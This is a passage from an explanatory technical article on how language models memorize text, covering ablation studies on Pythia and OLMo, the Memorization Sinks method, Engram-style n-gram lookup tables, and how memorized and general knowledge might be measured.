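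Updates from other texts tended to undo the memorization of frequent passages, especially in the lowest layers, but had little effect on rare ones on average. This would explain why the model needed many copies to memorize frequent passages but few to memorize rare ones. The analysis relies on simulated updates at saved stages of training, because the Pythia developers didn't release the full state of the training algorithm.

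The rare group may include passages that are not truly memorized. Huang and colleagues examined passages that a Pythia model could recite even though exact counts showed few copies. Over half followed a template, and others were variants of more common texts. In a direct test, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained once on a new passage could recite only about 12 tokens of it, even with training batches much smaller than Pythia's usual ones.

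Memorization and general language ability developed together early in the training of the 1-billion-parameter model. By step 10,000 of 143,000, the model correctly predicted over 80 percent of the tokens in the memorized passages, almost twice the share for the controls. Its performance on a grammar test levelled off at about the same time.

Eichin and colleagues then ranked the weights outside the embedding table by how much each had helped lower the loss on the memorized passages. Setting only 0.002% of them to zero, or roughly 20,000 weights, stopped the model from reciting any of the test passages. The loss on the control passages changed little.

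At 2 bits each, 20,000 weights could hold 40,000 bits, more than enough for the 64 tested continuations of 32 tokens, but they don't necessarily contain the text. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head also stopped recitation. Eichin and colleagues suggest that a head in the first layer is part of a mechanism shared by many memorized passages. Disabling such a mechanism could stop recitation even if the text remains stored elsewhere in the weights.

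The location of a successful edit is weak evidence of where the text is stored. Merullo and colleagues stopped most recitation by editing layers 23 to 25 of OLMo 2, but the most important weights in Pythia were mostly in lower layers. The models differ, but recitation also depends on a chain of calculations through the network, and breaking that chain at any point can stop recitation.

### Giving memorized text its own neurons

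Developers could avoid the search by deciding in advance where a model stores repeated text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested two ways of doing this on children's stories, 20,000 of which appeared once and 100 of which appeared 128 times each.

In the first method, repeated stories could change only one group of MLP neurons, and all other stories could change only the rest. The model learned more slowly and predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories made its predictions worse still. The two groups learned from different texts, but they were used together during training and came to depend on each other.

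The second method worked better. Every story, including the repeated ones, trained the same 70 percent of the MLP neurons. Each story also activated its own fixed selection from the other 30 percent, so other stories rarely overwrote what those neurons had learned.

After training, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the whole pool. The model still predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. An ordinary model reduces its loss on the repeated stories almost to zero, but with the pool off, the loss was about two-thirds that of a model that hadn't memorized them. Since loss is code length, switching off the pool eliminated roughly two-thirds of the savings in bits from memorizing the stories, and the shared neurons still provided the other third.

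The method also worked with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained mainly on web text. Switching off the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. However, the method needs a label that identifies copies of the same text. The 30 percent figure is also a design choice, so it isn't an estimate of how many neurons an ordinary model uses for storage.

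### Lookup tables for short phrases

Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University, gives a model a separate table for common word sequences. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, explain how it works:

1. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in several large tables.
2. The program fetches those rows, which contain numbers learned in training, and joins them together.
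3. The network compares the result with its current internal values and computes a weight between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the result it uses.

The tables don't contain text, and different phrases can share a row. The weight in the last step tends to be high at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

An ordinary model has to recognize such phrases with its regular layers. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work in which a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". The internal values at "Wales" represent only the country in the first layers, a royal title by the fourth layer, and Diana herself by the sixth. A network with Engram reaches a similar stage in fewer layers. Layer 5 of a 27-billion-parameter Engram model had values that most closely resembled those in about layer 12 of a comparable model without the tables.

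Cheng and colleagues also looked for the best table size. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant, and varied how the parameters that are inactive for a given token were split between experts and tables. Giving the tables 20 to 25 percent of these parameters worked best. In the larger of two tests, this lowered the loss by 0.02 bits per token compared with using experts alone.

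A model with about 60 percent of its inactive parameters in tables did roughly as well as one with none, so the loss depends only weakly on how those parameters are divided. The results therefore don't show that an ordinary model uses 20 to 25 percent of its capacity for storage. The tables also helped with more than factual recall. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they raised the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9, but the score on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, only from 19.2 to 19.4.

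When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a trained model, it kept 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They caution that the results could be distorted because the rest of the network had never learned to work without the tables.

Larger models now use similar tables. DeepSeek gave them 196 billion parameters in a released model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, compared three such models with and without their tables:

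| Model | Facts (PopQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 88.2 → 82.2 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 97.6 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 80.8 → 28.5 | 90.8 → 13.0 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

Without its tables, DeepSeek's model lost over half of its PopQA score but almost none of its ability to solve maths problems. It still answered about a fifth of the PopQA questions, so many facts must be stored outside the tables. LongCat lost nearly all of its abilities. Its tables may hold more than facts, or the rest of the network may depend on them, as in Ghosal and colleagues' first method. The drop in a score therefore doesn't measure how much information the tables contain.

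Compression gives a better estimate. Han and colleagues reduced DeepSeek's tables from 203 GB to 51 GB, using about 2 bits per value. The PopQA score fell only from 44.2 to 43.7, and the average over all tasks didn't fall. On these tests, the model therefore needs at most about 400 billion bits from its tables. That figure includes whatever the tables contribute to general language ability as well as facts.

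### What a measured division would require

None of the studies in this section measures how many bits a model holds about particular texts and how many it holds about regularities shared across texts. Morris and colleagues provide suitable definitions for this measurement by distinguishing unintended memorization from generalization. Researchers could use requential coding to estimate an upper limit on the total information in the model, then subtract the unintended memorization to get an upper limit on the rest.

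One weight can contribute to both memorized text and shared rules, so dividing the two wouldn't have to mean sorting the weights into two groups. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, for example, the shared neurons still held part of the repeated stories. If someone claimed to have found the weights that store particular texts, removing those weights would test the claim. The code length of the memorized passages should rise to that of comparable passages the model has never seen, and the code length of new text should stay the same.

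Ghosal and colleagues come closest to passing this test. They removed about two-thirds of the memorized bits with little or no harm to predictions on new stories, but they had designed their model for this purpose and knew which stories it had memorized. Merullo and colleagues edited an ordinary model, which mostly stopped reciting memorized text, but its loss on new text rose by 0.26 bits per token. They also measured recitation in matching tokens, not bits.

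Researchers would also have to decide how to count facts that appear on many pages, because under Morris and colleagues' definition the count depends on whether the reference model has learned them.
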